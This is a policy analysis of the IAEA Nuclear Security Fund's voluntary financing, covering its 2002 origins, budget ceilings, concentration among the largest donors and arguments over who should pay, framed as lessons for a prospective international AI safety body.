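# The IAEA Nuclear Security Fund: voluntary money, few donors, and what this implies for an international AI safety body

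## The IAEA, its nuclear security work and its sources of money

The Nuclear Security Fund is an account at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that holds voluntary contributions, most of them from governments. The agency opened it in March 2002 and uses the money to help countries prevent the theft, smuggling and sabotage of nuclear and other radioactive material. The agency relies mainly on mandatory dues from all member states for its better-known work, the inspections that check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. An international AI safety body would have to choose between these two kinds of money or mix them, and the Fund provides more than twenty years of experience with voluntary contributions.

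### The agency and who runs it

The IAEA was founded in 1957 and is based in Vienna. It belongs to the United Nations family but has its own founding treaty (the Statute), membership and budget. Timor-Leste recently became the 182nd member state, according to *Southern Africa*, an allAfrica news report on the agency's September 2026 annual meeting.

That meeting is the General Conference, in which every member has a seat. It sets priorities, approves the budget and fixes the scale by which members share the cost. The 35-state Board of Governors makes most decisions during the rest of the year. It examines the programme and budget and makes recommendations to the Conference. It also approves safeguards agreements and safety standards, and appoints the Director General with the Conference's consent. Some Board seats go to the states with the most advanced nuclear technology and the Conference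 elects the others, according to *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The eleven states elected in September 2026 included Brazil, Sweden, Honduras and Angola. The Secretariat, the agency's staff under Director General Rafael Grossi, carries out the work.

### Security, safety and safeguards

Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage, smuggling and other malicious acts involving nuclear or other radioactive material. The material need not be fit for a bomb. Hospitals and factories, for example, use strong radiation sources that travel by road. The theft of a van carrying one is a nuclear security case even if the thief didn't know the source was there. According to Environment Africa Magazine (2026), states reported 4,626 incidents to the agency's Incident and Trafficking Database from 1993 to the end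 of 2025, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts. Almost 55 per cent of those thefts, about 400, happened during transport, and the material is still missing in more than 59 per cent of the transport cases.

Nuclear safety means preventing accidents and limiting their effects. In the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, a tsunami flooded the emergency generators and three reactors melted down. Safety and security overlap when somebody attacks a plant. In an IAEA (2026) statement of 8 June, Grossi told the Board that a drone strike on 17 May had damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, and that the plant had needed diesel generators for backup power. Stopping the drone is a security task, but keeping a reactor cool when its normal power supply fails is a safety task, whether an attack or a storm caused the failure.

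Safeguards are the inspections and other checks the IAEA uses to verify that nuclear material does not go into weapons. In September 2026, Grossi told the General Conference that the agency had been forced to withdraw its inspectors from Iran, the Turkish newspaper Dünya reported in *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı*. He said that, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June, the agency had verified nothing on the ground there for more than six months, and that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent.

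Safeguards inspectors have a legal basis for requesting access, because states have signed agreements that provide for inspection. According to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, inspectors made nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations in 2025, and 190 states had agreements in force. Nuclear security has no such inspectorate. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025), the "responsibility for nuclear security within a State rests entirely with that State". The agency assists only when a state asks.

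Treaties impose nuclear security duties on states, which meet them with their own police, customs officers and guards. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material had 165 parties at the end of 2024, and its amendment, which entered into force in 2016, had 137, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* (2025). Neither text gives the IAEA a right to check whether states comply. Governments have a motive to keep it that way, since the details of a site's defences would help an attacker. This arrangement also affects funding, because the agency owes inspections under safeguards agreements to all its members, while a training course requested by one ministry can wait for a donor if necessary.

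### What the security programme does

The Board approves the security work in four-year programmes called Nuclear Security Plans. The IAEA has published detailed counts for 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2025, when the 2022–2025 plan was in force.

In that year the agency completed five missions of its International Physical Protection Advisory Service. At a government's invitation, a team of agency staff and specialists from other countries reviews how the host carries out its treaty duties and how closely its site protection follows agency guidance, then gives advice. One team visited the Mihama nuclear power plant in Japan in July 2024. The agency publicises these missions only as far as its confidentiality arrangements with the host allow. It also completed three advisory missions on the regulation of radiation safety and nuclear security, and one mission under a separate security advisory service.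 Another fifteen missions, to countries including Chad, Kazakhstan and Kuwait, reviewed the national plans in which a state and the agency set out what the state's security system still lacks.

The agency also lends equipment from a stock of more than 1,590 detection and monitoring items, and during the year it lent 428 of them to five member states. Some borrowers are hosts of large public events, who for a few weeks need radiation detectors and people trained to read them. Cameroon, for example, received this support for the Africa Cup of Nations. The agency assisted with four such events in the reporting year and with 78 events in 48 host states over two decades, according to its review.

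Training is a large part of the agency's nuclear security work. The agency held 144 security training events in the year, all but eight entirely in person, and more than 4,000 people completed 6,400 online modules. Its training and demonstration centre, which opened in October 2023, hosted 46 events for over 700 participants and experts. The training covers how to inspect shipments, handle crime scenes with radioactive evidence, protect a plant's computers and deal with the risk of theft by employees.

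During the year the agency helped remove nine disused high-activity radioactive sources from one state, was partway through removing twelve more from six states, and dealt with requests for stronger physical protection at thirty facilities in twelve states. It helped thirteen countries draft laws and regulations. It also processed 204 notification forms for the trafficking database, which do not necessarily represent 204 separate thefts or losses. The database depends on governments to report, and some do not take part, so its totals are minimum figures.

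Nearly all of these numbers measure the programme's activity and reach, so they cannot show whether it prevented any thefts. The IAEA does try to come closer to measuring results by testing trainees before and after selected courses and surveying them six months later to learn whether they have used what they learned. It says the findings give "stakeholders, including donors" evidence of impact, and it mentions donors because they pay for most of the programme.

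### Where the money comes from

The IAEA has three sources of money. The regular budget funds its standing programme and comes from assessed dues, which each member state must pay under an agreed scale. The Technical Cooperation Fund finances development projects from voluntary payments against agreed national targets. Extrabudgetary contributions are voluntary payments outside both, and the Nuclear Security Fund is one of the accounts that receive them. The figures below are planned amounts for 2026 from *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025), and they do not add up exactly because of rounding.

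| Part of the 2026 plan | € million | Share of total | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | 442.1 | 58% | Members, almost entirely through compulsory dues |
| Technical cooperation programme | 129.1 | 17% | Members against voluntary targets, other donors, and a small sum from participating countries |
| "Unfunded" operational work | 159.4 | 21% | Donors, if they choose to |
| "Unfunded" capital investment | 28.2 | 4% | Donors, if they choose to |
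| Total resources | 758.9 | 100% | |

The regular budget is €442.1 million, of which €436.1 million is for operations and €6.0 million for capital investment. Dues provide €439.0 million, and interest and travel rebates provide the remaining €3 million or so. Safeguards and related verification receive the largest share of the operational money, €171.4 million or 39 per cent. Nuclear safety and nuclear security together receive €42.8 million, about 10 per cent. Across all programmes, salaries and employee benefits account for 74 per cent, so the agency could cut little quickly if the dues fell short.

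The total is the same as in 2025. The Secretariat had proposed raising the budget with prices, by 3.8 per cent a year. Members instead agreed on zero nominal growth, meaning the same sum each year, which cut €51.0 million from the proposal for 2026 and 2027. Inflation then reduces what the dues buy, while the agency reports growing demand for its services.

Under Article XIV of the Statute, the Board divides the agency's expenses among the members by a scale that the General Conference fixes. The Conference must be guided by the principles that the United Nations uses for its own regular budget. The UN General Assembly has set the UN scale for 2025 to 2027 and aims to make it reflect each country's capacity to pay. Afghanistan's rate is 0.005 per cent and Albania's is 0.010 per cent. The two largest payers are China at 20.004 per cent and the United States at 22.000 per cent, according to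 the regular-budget rates listed in a UN table for a peacekeeping mission. If the IAEA applied those rates unchanged to its €439.0 million, Afghanistan would owe about €22,000 for 2026 and the United States about €96.6 million.

The agency's rates differ somewhat from the UN's because it bases its scale on its own membership, as the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) explains. Fewer states belong to the IAEA than to the United Nations, so large contributors pay a larger share. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an opinion piece on the website nuclear-news, puts the joint share of the United States and China at 45 per cent, against 42 per cent on the UN scale, and says both have been paying late.

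Members are obliged to pay because the Statute is a treaty, and a state that joins the agency accepts all of it, including Article XIV. Once the Conference has approved a budget and a scale, each member owes its share, even if its government wanted a smaller budget or different priorities. A member whose unpaid dues reach the amount it owed for the preceding two years loses its vote, unless the Conference accepts that the cause was beyond its control. By contrast, a government that gives nothing to the Nuclear Security Fund breaches no obligation and keeps its vote.

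Each IAEA member has a target for its contribution to the Technical Cooperation Fund, but no legal duty to meet it. Developing countries are the main beneficiaries, in fields such as cancer treatment, farming and water supply. The Vienna Group of Ten, a group of states that works together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, counted 146 member states that have taken part in technical cooperation, 35 of them among the least developed countries. The agency expects €129.1 million for this work in 2026: €92.1 million in core project funding, €35.0 million from extrabudgetary donors and €2.0 million in national participation costs. The targets have evidently not removed the worry about whether the money will arrive. In September 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on members to make the Fund's income "predictable and sustainable", according to WAM's *World is moving with great optimism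 towards peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (2026). This source hardly matters for nuclear security, since the 2026 plan has no technical cooperation money on the nuclear security line.

The IAEA calls activities "unfunded" when it has planned and priced them but the regular budget does not cover them. They depend on extrabudgetary money, and if donors do not give enough, the agency has to shrink, postpone or drop them. In an ordinary year, much of the money may well come. Still, the headline figure of €758.9 million is larger than the sum the agency can rely on, because it includes €187.6 million, about a quarter of the total, for unfunded operational and capital items.

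Essential work can also be listed as unfunded. The unfunded operational column for 2026 includes €33.5 million for safeguards, the work the agency is best known for, and the largest entry in that column is nuclear security.

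## Why nuclear security was funded by donation

Nuclear security is the largest entry in the unfunded column because in March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Board approved the agency's first comprehensive plan against nuclear terrorism and chose to pay for it with donations. Urgency explains much of that choice, but not why the arrangement is still in place more than twenty years later. The reason for that lies in how members fight over the agency's budget.

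### What makes a contribution voluntary

No scale or target sets how much a government should give to the Nuclear Security Fund. Trevor Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, called the Fund "literally purely voluntary" in *What Price Nuclear Governance?* (2016), a study of the IAEA's finances.

He contrasts the Nuclear Security Fund with the Technical Cooperation Fund, which sets each member a target based on its rate for the regular budget. Diplomats call these payments "assessed voluntary contributions", and everyone can see how far a member fell short. In 2014 payments reached 89.5 per cent of the target. Seventy-nine members paid in full and 23 paid in part, which implies that at least 50 of the 162 members paid nothing. Most of the money still arrived, so the target evidently influences the governments with large shares. The Nuclear Security Fund has no such targets, so nobody can say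 that a rich government giving €50,000 has paid too little.

Voluntary gifts can also be made in kind, as goods or services such as detectors, the use of a training site, or an expert whose home government keeps paying the salary. By August 2002 eight states had offered the security programme such gifts. Six of them (Finland, France, Germany, India, Romania and Turkey) had pledged no cash to the Fund by then, according to the list in the IAEA's *Nuclear Security* (2002), a progress report to the Board and the General Conference. In-kind help can be valuable, but the agency can't pay salaries with lent equipment. It also leaves such help out of its budget calculations, as Findlay notes, so the published totals understate what donors provide.

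### The decision of March 2002

The agency was already working on nuclear security before the 2001 attacks. It had given occasional training in physical protection since the early 1970s, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Plan* page. Its August 2001 report to members, *Measures to Improve the Security of Nuclear Materials and Other Radioactive Materials*, described its work against nuclear smuggling. The attacks led members to ask for more. At the General Conference that September, they told Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, to review everything the agency did that could help prevent nuclear terrorism.

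ElBaradei took a first set of proposals to the Board in November 2001. The Board told him to go ahead urgently with already approved work for which he had the resources. The United States and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-governmental organisation, each pledged $1.2 million that month.

ElBaradei returned in March with a plan covering eight areas, including the protection of nuclear sites, the detection of smuggling, the security of radioactive sources and the response to an attack. The IAEA (2002) put the cost at $12 million a year, and ElBaradei proposed a separate $20 million a year for urgent security upgrades and equipment at nuclear facilities. At its meeting of 18 to 22 March, the Board approved the plan "in principle", along with the Fund. Governments had by then pledged $4.6 million, about 14 per cent of the combined $32 million. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering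 International described the pledges as far short of even the $12 million.

The progress report of August 2002 comes closest to an official explanation. In it, the IAEA said it used voluntary money because some of the measures were urgent and members held a "range of views" on how to finance them. The Board had agreed to this mechanism, but the IAEA promised to review it in one to two years, once it had more experience with the programme.

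### Urgency

Raising the money through compulsory dues would have been slow. According to Findlay, the Secretariat starts work on a budget late in the year before members adopt it, then submits a draft to a Board committee in May, to the Board around July and to the General Conference in September. On that timetable, a plan tabled in March 2002 could not have drawn on new dues before January 2003. Even then, members would have had to change the second year of a two-year budget, since the next full programme covered 2004 and 2005.

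Donors could move faster, but in practice they were only slightly faster. By 2 August 2002 they had pledged $7.7 million, about two thirds of it from the United States. The agency had received $3.4 million, which was 44 per cent of the pledges and 28 per cent of what the plan needed for a year. The Secretariat started with the needs that members and a new advisory group of experts considered most urgent. It reported reviews of physical protection in Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Lithuania and Romania, and workshops in several countries on how to define the threat a site must withstand. Some of the work it listed began before the Fund existed, such as its help to Georgia in January 2002 with two large abandoned radiation sources. The agency had no money for further projects on transport security, and it was delaying improvements to its trafficking database until it had the resources.

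So voluntary money gave the programme a partial start several months earlier than dues could have. That advantage was gone by 2004, because the agency could by then have included the work in an ordinary budget. But in 2016 Findlay found that the Fund still paid for most of the agency's substantive security work, which he thought an outsider would consider a "quintessential core function".

### A ceiling on the regular budget

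The main payers were holding the regular budget down long before 2001. In most years since 1985 they have imposed zero real growth, which lets the budget rise only with inflation. Western governments began this policy across the United Nations system to stop budgets from climbing and to force savings. They coordinate it through the Geneva Group, founded in 1964, whose members each pay more than 1 per cent of the costs. The group had 17 members when Findlay wrote, including Japan, Germany, Russia and Mexico, with the United Kingdom and the United States as permanent chairs.

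Findlay recounts what happened to Directors General who asked for more:

| Budget | Request | What members approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | 22% increase | 2.8% for prices in 2008, after the Board refused 4.6% |
| 2010 | 11% increase | 2.7% real growth, plus 2.7% for prices |
| 2011 | 11% increase | 3%, including 1% for prices |
| 2012 | just over 5% | 2.1%, including 1.1% for prices |

Under such a ceiling, a new $12 million programme has to take its money from an existing one, and every existing programme has defenders on the Board. Donations can fund the new programme without raising the ceiling. This also helps explain why the United States co-chaired the group that restrained the regular budget while making by far the largest pledge to the Fund. A government can decide each time whether to donate, but a rise in the regular budget tends to become the starting point for the next negotiation,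 and the government has to pay its share whether or not it still supports the programme.

The ceiling on the regular budget was never absolute. In 2003, with support from the George W. Bush administration, members agreed to raise that budget by 10 per cent, spread over 2004 to 2007. The agency had promised to review how it paid for security in that same period. The combined share of nuclear safety and security in the regular budget grew after 2001, and some of the new money may well have gone to security. But members did not use the increase to start funding the whole security programme from dues.

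Members have since limited the regular budget more tightly. The budget for 2024 and 2025 kept to zero real growth, with a price adjustment of 2.4 per cent, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2024–2025*. In 2025 members held the budget for 2026 and 2027 to zero nominal growth, €51.0 million below the proposal. If they had granted the proposed price rises evenly across programmes, nuclear security would have received about €0.3 million more in 2026 and €0.6 million more in 2027. Together, those amounts equal about 1 per cent of the €84.9 million that the agency hopes to raise from donors for security over the two years. The freeze does little direct damage to the nuclear security programme, which receives so little from dues, but it also prevents the programme from turning to the regular budget when donations fall.

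### Doubts about the agency's role

Some members also had reason to ask whether the IAEA should work on security, since each state is responsible for its own. ElBaradei evidently expected this objection. In a March 2002 statement to the Board, released by the IAEA, he said that the new activities would not "diminish the primary responsibility of the State on all matters of security" and that they would supplement national efforts where cooperation was indispensable.

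Governments were setting similar limits in treaty talks at the time. The experts drafting the amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material worked from an agreed list of exclusions, which included any duty to report to other countries on physical protection, any peer review mechanism and any mandatory international oversight. A state that refused to let outsiders inspect its own security was unlikely to welcome a permanent charge for an international security programme.

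Reluctant members could also cite the Statute, which, according to Findlay, describes only administration and verification as core functions for the regular budget to pay for. The issue has not entirely disappeared, as the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Plan 2022-2025* still includes an assurance that the planned activities accord with the Statute.

This evidence is indirect. The "range of views" that the agency reported in 2002 concerned how to finance the plan. The agency's report does not record any government opposing the plan itself, and the General Conference had asked for the review that led to it. It seems more likely that members accepted a role for the agency but disagreed about how large it should be and who should pay. Voluntary funding allowed the Board to approve the work without settling either question.

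### The bargain over technical cooperation

Any proposal to raise dues for security would also have run into the agency's oldest budget dispute. Developing countries joined largely for help with the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, safeguards took a growing share of the regular budget, almost half by the early 1980s, while technical cooperation depended on voluntary payments. Developing countries demanded that the agency fund technical cooperation from dues too, or at least let it grow in step with safeguards.

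The major donors refused, arguing that development aid is voluntary by its nature. They also feared, in Findlay's account, that if everything were in one budget, developing countries would block increases for safeguards until they got the same or more for technical cooperation. In 1981 the General Conference, where the donors can be outvoted, passed a resolution calling for dues or some equally assured source. The Board responded with the system of national targets. The two sides have loosely linked spending on safeguards and technical cooperation ever since. Technical cooperation spending was 69.5 per cent of the safeguards budget in 2006 and 50 per cent in 2012.

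The dispute had already produced a second concession, called shielding. In 1971 the Board decided that poorer members should not pay their full share of safeguards costs, because most of the nuclear industry under inspection belonged to rich countries. A member qualified if its national income per head was less than one third of the average of the ten richest members. Qualifying members got a discount on the safeguards part of their dues, and the richest members made up the difference, so the agency received the same total.

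By 2014 the system gave discounts to 116 members, while 32 paid extra to subsidise them and 14 did neither. The discounts totalled just over €6.1 million in 2015. China saved nearly €1.8 million, and the United States paid about €2 million more than it otherwise would have. Members had agreed in 2006 to phase out the discounts. They were divided into four groups, and the better-off groups would lose their discounts first, with full payment due from 2012, 2017, 2022 and 2030. On that timetable, only the last group still has a discount in 2026.

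Findlay links nuclear security to the bargain between safeguards and technical cooperation. To many developing countries, a compulsory security programme would have looked like another Western priority charged to everyone. They could have asked for a matching rise in technical cooperation, or for a new discount, since shielding covers only safeguards. In August 2002 the IAEA reported assurances from its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, that better nuclear security would not come at the expense of technical cooperation in food, health, water and the environment, and that any new security work in the technical cooperation programme would require additional money. The records from that year show that ElBaradei took the worry seriously, but not that the bargain determined how nuclear security was funded.

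For the poorest members, at least, the dispute was more about principle than money. The agency seeks €43.0 million from donors for security in 2026. If members split that sum at their UN rates, Afghanistan would pay 0.005 per cent, or about €2,100.

### From pledge letter to donor report

On its *How to Contribute* page, the IAEA asks governments that want to give to the Fund to consult the Secretariat before announcing a contribution. The consultation matters because the agency invites contributions for three purposes: the security programme in general, its training and demonstration centre near Vienna, and selected projects that respond to member states' priority needs but lack funds. The Secretariat will supply the list of projects on request.

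The government then sends a pledge letter. The letter must state that the contribution is for the Nuclear Security Fund, name the donor and a contact, and give the amount or, for a gift in kind, describe the goods or services. The agency starts its formal acceptance process and replies. A company or other non-state partner must also pass vetting.

The published guidance doesn't cover what happens after a contribution is accepted, but the general process is clear enough. The money goes to activities under the Nuclear Security Plan. The Secretariat can choose among them if the government gave to the programme in general, but has less choice, or none, if the government named a project or region. Spending also depends partly on the recipients, since the agency's needs vary with the number and complexity of the requests it receives. For example, the agency can't spend money given for an advisory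 mission until a country wants one.

Finally, donors learn how their contributions were used. According to the IAEA's *Resource Mobilization and the Nuclear Security Fund* page, the agency holds regular coordination meetings for donors, writes reports for individual donors and keeps an online dashboard for each. But when Findlay wrote, neither the regular budget nor the contributions included extra money for raising and administering voluntary funds, so this work took up staff time meant for other things.

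### How much of the work dues pay for

The Nuclear Security Plans made the emergency measure of 2002 routine. The Board approved further plans in 2005, 2009, 2013 and 2017. It approved the plan for 2022 to 2025 on 14 September 2021 and recommended that the General Conference call on members to contribute to the Fund, according to the IAEA's *Plan de Seguridad Física Nuclear para 2022-2025* (2021). The IAEA (2025) discussed the scope of the next plan, for 2026 to 2029, with members and intended to submit the plan to the Board in September 2025.

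Dues have paid for some of the security work from the beginning. In 2002 the Board reserved voluntary money for "new and expanded" activities and left the funding of existing ones unchanged. The agency's experts were also due to consider the security items in the 2004–2005 budget. In the years that followed, the regular budget took on somewhat more of the work, while the Fund grew and remained the main source of money, though the size of these changes is less clear. The current budget gives exact figures. The table compares the operational money planned for 2026 for nuclear security, the agency's safety programmes and safeguards.

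| Programme | Regular budget, € million | Sought from donors, € million | Technical cooperation, € million | Regular budget's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security | 7.3 | 43.0 | 0 | 15% |
| Radioactive waste and environmental safety | 4.4 | 2.6 | 10.9 | 25% |
| Radiation and transport safety | 8.8 | 4.5 | 11.8 | 35% |
| Safety of nuclear installations | 12.2 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 43% |
| Emergency preparedness and response | 5.1 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 53% |
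| Safeguards implementation | 150.1 | 33.5 | 0 | 82% |

The plan for 2027 is nearly the same, with €7.3 million for security from the regular budget and €41.9 million sought from donors. The regular figure was also €7.3 million in 2025, so inflation is slowly reducing what the compulsory part can buy. No other safety or security programme depends on donors nearly as much. Security receives 17 per cent of the regular money for nuclear safety and security but accounts for 70 per cent of what the agency wants donors to add.

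In these figures, about one euro in seven of the nuclear security programme's funding comes from the regular budget. The common claim, made in a resolution in the U.S. House of Representatives, that the agency's Office of Nuclear Security (a division by 2016) "relies almost exclusively on voluntary funding" is therefore overstated as a description of the whole programme. The regular budget's share is probably somewhat higher, because the table leaves out €5.0 million in management costs shared by nuclear safety and security. Even if all of that belonged to security, the share would rise to a little over a fifth.

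If donors gave only half of the €43.0 million, dues would cover a quarter of a much smaller programme. The claim is fair, however, if it refers only to the activities in the Nuclear Security Plan. The IAEA based the 2022–2025 plan on the security part of its ordinary budget, but the plan describes the activities that the IAEA proposed to pay for from the Fund. "Mostly voluntary" would be accurate for the whole programme.

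### The case for donation

The best argument for the Fund is that the realistic alternative in 2002 was a much smaller programme. Members disagreed about financing, the main payers were resisting increases to the regular budget, and developing countries had a long-standing claim to any new money. ElBaradei would have needed all of these groups to give way at once to win a compulsory charge. For donations, he needed only the Board's approval and a few willing governments, and he had both by the end of March. Governments that thought security was a national matter, or that had no nuclear plants and more pressing needs, didn't have to pay, so they had little reason to block the Fund.

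Much of this argument is sound, but it can be overstated. The agency had been doing security work for three decades before the Fund existed, and some of it would have continued, and perhaps grown, on regular money. Donations made the expansion possible. Members might also have agreed to pay for it through the regular budget, since they approved a 10 per cent increase in that budget only a year later, when the Bush administration supported it. The argument is strongest for the first two or three years and weakens with every later plan that the Board has approved on the same terms.

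Funding by donation also fits poorly with ElBaradei's own argument for the plan. According to excerpts published by the Acronym Institute, he told the Board that financing it would benefit all states "regardless of the existence or size of their nuclear programmes", because stolen material crosses borders. If he was right, the members that gave nothing have benefited at the donors' expense.

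## How much depends on the largest donors

By July 2003 the United States had pledged two-thirds of the money promised to the Nuclear Security Fund, and 21 other donors had pledged the rest. The number of donors is therefore a poor measure of how much the agency depends on any one of them. A better measure is donor concentration, the share of a fund's income that comes from its few largest contributors. A fund with forty donors, one of which provides most of the money, is much more concentrated than a fund with five equal donors.

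### Three measures

The simplest measure is the largest donor's share, which is the proportion of funding that would be lost if that donor stopped giving. The combined share of the top four donors shows how much of the money comes from a small group, but not how evenly its members give. Four donors could provide 80 per cent of a fund by giving 20 per cent each, or one could give 77 per cent and the others 1 per cent each.

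The concentration index is the sum of every donor's squared share. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. With four equal donors, the index is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If one donor gives 70 per cent and three give 10 per cent each, the index is 0.49 + 0.03, or 0.52. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of equal donors, which is 4 in the first case and 1.9 in the second.

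### The pledges of July 2003

The IAEA published a list of what each donor had pledged by 31 July 2003, from which all three measures can be calculated. Pledges totalled $22.93 million. Shares in the table are rounded.

| Donor | Pledge, $ million | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.40 | 67.2% | 0.451 |
| Canada | 3.07 | 13.4% | 0.018 |
| United Kingdom | 1.18 | 5.2% | 0.003 |
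| Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) | 1.15 | 5.0% | 0.003 |
| Netherlands, Japan and France together | 1.47 | 6.4% | 0.001 |
| Fifteen other states together | 0.66 | 2.9% | less than 0.001 |
| All 22 donors | 22.93 | 100% | 0.476 |

The top four donors, one of them a private organisation, pledged 91 per cent of the money. The concentration index was 0.476, about the same as if the Fund had two equal donors. The American pledge alone accounts for 95 per cent of the index. The median pledge was about $49,000, so a typical donor added very little money.

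The American share had been about the same in August 2002, when pledges were only a third as large.

Of the money pledged, the agency had received only $13.3 million by the end of July 2003, and it did not publish a breakdown by donor. At least $5.8 million of this, or 43 per cent, must have come from the United States, even if every other donor had paid in full. The calculation omits gifts in kind. Eleven states had offered services, equipment or the use of facilities, and six of them (China, Finland, Germany, India, Pakistan and Turkey) had pledged no cash.

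The index measures how evenly donors give, not how much, so a lower index can accompany a smaller Fund. If the United States had pledged nothing in 2003, the index would have fallen to about 0.23, equivalent to more than four equal donors, but pledges would have been only $7.5 million, a third of the actual total.

### Who gives now

For 2024 the IAEA named the governments that contributed but not how much each gave, so the same calculation cannot be done for that year. It counted 38 donors (21 states, the European Union and 16 non-governmental donors), up from 35 in 2023. The non-governmental donors make the donor base look broader than it is, because until recently non-governmental contributions came mostly from organisations that used exhibition space at the agency's conferences. Some donors have since promised specialised equipment for its training centre.

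A donor's share of the Fund in 2024 would depend heavily on which total one used, and IAEA sources conflict on whether the total rose or fell that year. IAEA's *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025) put contributions €4.2 million lower than in 2023. The agency's nuclear security review for 2024 reported that the Fund's least restricted contributions came to €3.9 million, or 9 per cent of the total, compared with €2 million, or 8 per cent, in 2023. Those percentages imply that the total rose from roughly €25 million to €43 million. The two documents may be counting money at different stages between pledge and payment.

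Donors' own accounts help only a little. The Congressional Research Service's *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions* (2021) put the main American appropriation for voluntary contributions to the agency at $94.8 million a year from 2017 to 2020, but that covers the whole agency, and most American voluntary money went to technical cooperation. The European Union has been more specific. It told the Board in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026) that it had given nearly €67 million to the agency's nuclear security work since 2003. Its latest allocation is €7.2 million for 2024 to 2027, an average of €1.8 million a year, or about 4 per cent of the €43.0 million the agency seeks from donors for 2026.

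It is also unclear whether the European donors should count as one donor or several. Ten EU member states gave separately from the Union in 2024, so the Union and its members made up 11 of the 22 governmental donors. They have separate budgets, and one can stop giving while the others continue. But they coordinate their positions in Vienna, and an economic crisis in Europe could affect many of them at once. Counting them as eleven independent donors in an index would probably understate the risk, while counting them as one would overstate it.

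According to the IAEA's *Contributions* page, 48 member states have ever contributed to the Fund, which leaves 134 of the present 182 members that never have. Only 25 states gave from 2020 to 2024, so 23 earlier donors gave nothing in that period. Contributions have ranged from a few thousand euros to over €11 million. These must be individual gifts rather than donors' totals, since the European Union's total is far above the upper figure. One gift of €11 million would cover about a quarter of what the agency seeks for 2026.

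The lists show that 13 of the 21 states that had pledged cash by July 2003 gave again in 2020–2024, including the six that had pledged the most. The eight that did not (Austria, Bulgaria, Greece, Iran, Ireland, Israel, Romania and Slovenia) had pledged only about $243,000 between them, or 1 per cent of the total. China, Germany, Italy and Spain gave in 2020–2024 but had not pledged cash by July 2003. These new donors have probably reduced the American share, but this is a guess, because the United States may have increased its own contributions.

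Many of the countries with the most dangerous material do not contribute. NTI, an early donor to the Fund, publishes a Nuclear Security Index that compares countries' security arrangements. An edition published after the agency's February 2020 security conference counted 22 countries with weapons-usable nuclear material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium that could go into a bomb. Ten of them had contributed to the Fund in the previous two years. Among the 46 countries and Taiwan with nuclear facilities, 14 had. These figures count gifts of any size, so they don't show whether countries paid a reasonable amount.

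### Why most members give little or nothing

Economists would expect this pattern, because members can benefit from the Fund's work without paying for it. Suppose that a €1 million project to secure radioactive sources prevents €3 million of expected harm, spread across many countries. A country that would suffer 1 per cent of the harm gains €30,000, so it has no financial reason to fund the project. A country that would suffer 40 per cent gains €1.2 million, so it benefits even if it pays the full €1 million. The other countries then get their share of the protection free. This free-riding tends to leave the countries with the most to lose paying the bill.

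Members have targets for contributions to the agency's Technical Cooperation Fund, but many pay nothing. In 1996, 72 of 124 member states did not contribute, yet most of those 72 received assistance, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety* by the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The fund still depended less on its largest donor than the Nuclear Security Fund did. The United States provided 32 per cent of its money in 1996, about half the U.S. share of pledges to the Nuclear Security Fund in 2003. Targets may have reduced this dependence, but the two funds also serve different purposes and appeal to different governments.

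Governments also disagree about how much they have at stake. In 2018, the United States ranked nuclear terrorism among the most significant threats to its security. The GAO found that other members see the matter differently when it interviewed officials from 12 member states and 20 experts for *Nuclear Security*, its 2019 audit of the agency's security programme. The old doubts about the agency's role in security and the worry about technical cooperation persisted, and some members also feared that the programme would create new obstacles to their civilian nuclear plans. The interviewees were not a representative sample, so their answers can't show how common these views are. They do show that a government may give nothing because it doubts the value of the work, rather than because it hopes somebody else will pay.

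Most of the countries that receive help from the Fund do not contribute to it. According to the IAEA, thirteen countries received help with drafting laws in the year to June 2025, including Colombia, Fiji, Uganda, Viet Nam and Yemen. None of the thirteen appears among the donors of 2020–2024. This is partly by design, since a country that could easily pay would need less help. But it means that a donor can stop giving with little loss to its own ministries, and the ministries that would lose most have no contributions to bargain with.

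Some donors also host the agency's nuclear security activities. The United States and Japan both gave to the Fund in 2024 and hosted missions of the agency's physical protection advisory service that year. Pakistan also contributed, and hosted several of the agency's security workshops and courses.

Calling the other members free-riders assumes that they ought to pay. *A Nuclear-User-Pays Model of International Security* (2012) disputes that assumption. It argues that a minority of countries create nuclear risks through their weapons, reactors and fuel plants, and receive the direct benefits, while everyone lives with the danger. The article disagrees with the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that all states benefit from the IAEA's work against the spread of nuclear weapons and should therefore pay more for it.

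Under the article's alternative, a board of experts would list each country's nuclear activities and multiply the severity of each risk by its probability. It would add up the results for each country and divide them by the world total. A country responsible for 20 per cent of the risk would pay 20 per cent of the cost. Weak border controls in a country that smugglers pass through would not count, because the smuggling depends on another country's nuclear industry. The article treats voluntary gifts to the Nuclear Security Fund as fair, but argues against obliging countries to pay for risks they did not create.

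This argument is persuasive for bomb material and reactors, but less so for the radioactive sources that hospitals and factories use worldwide. A country that imports such a source for cancer treatment benefits from it and creates some of the risk. The calculation would also be very difficult. The probability of theft depends on details of a site's defences that governments keep secret, and the article acknowledges the danger of publishing sensitive information.

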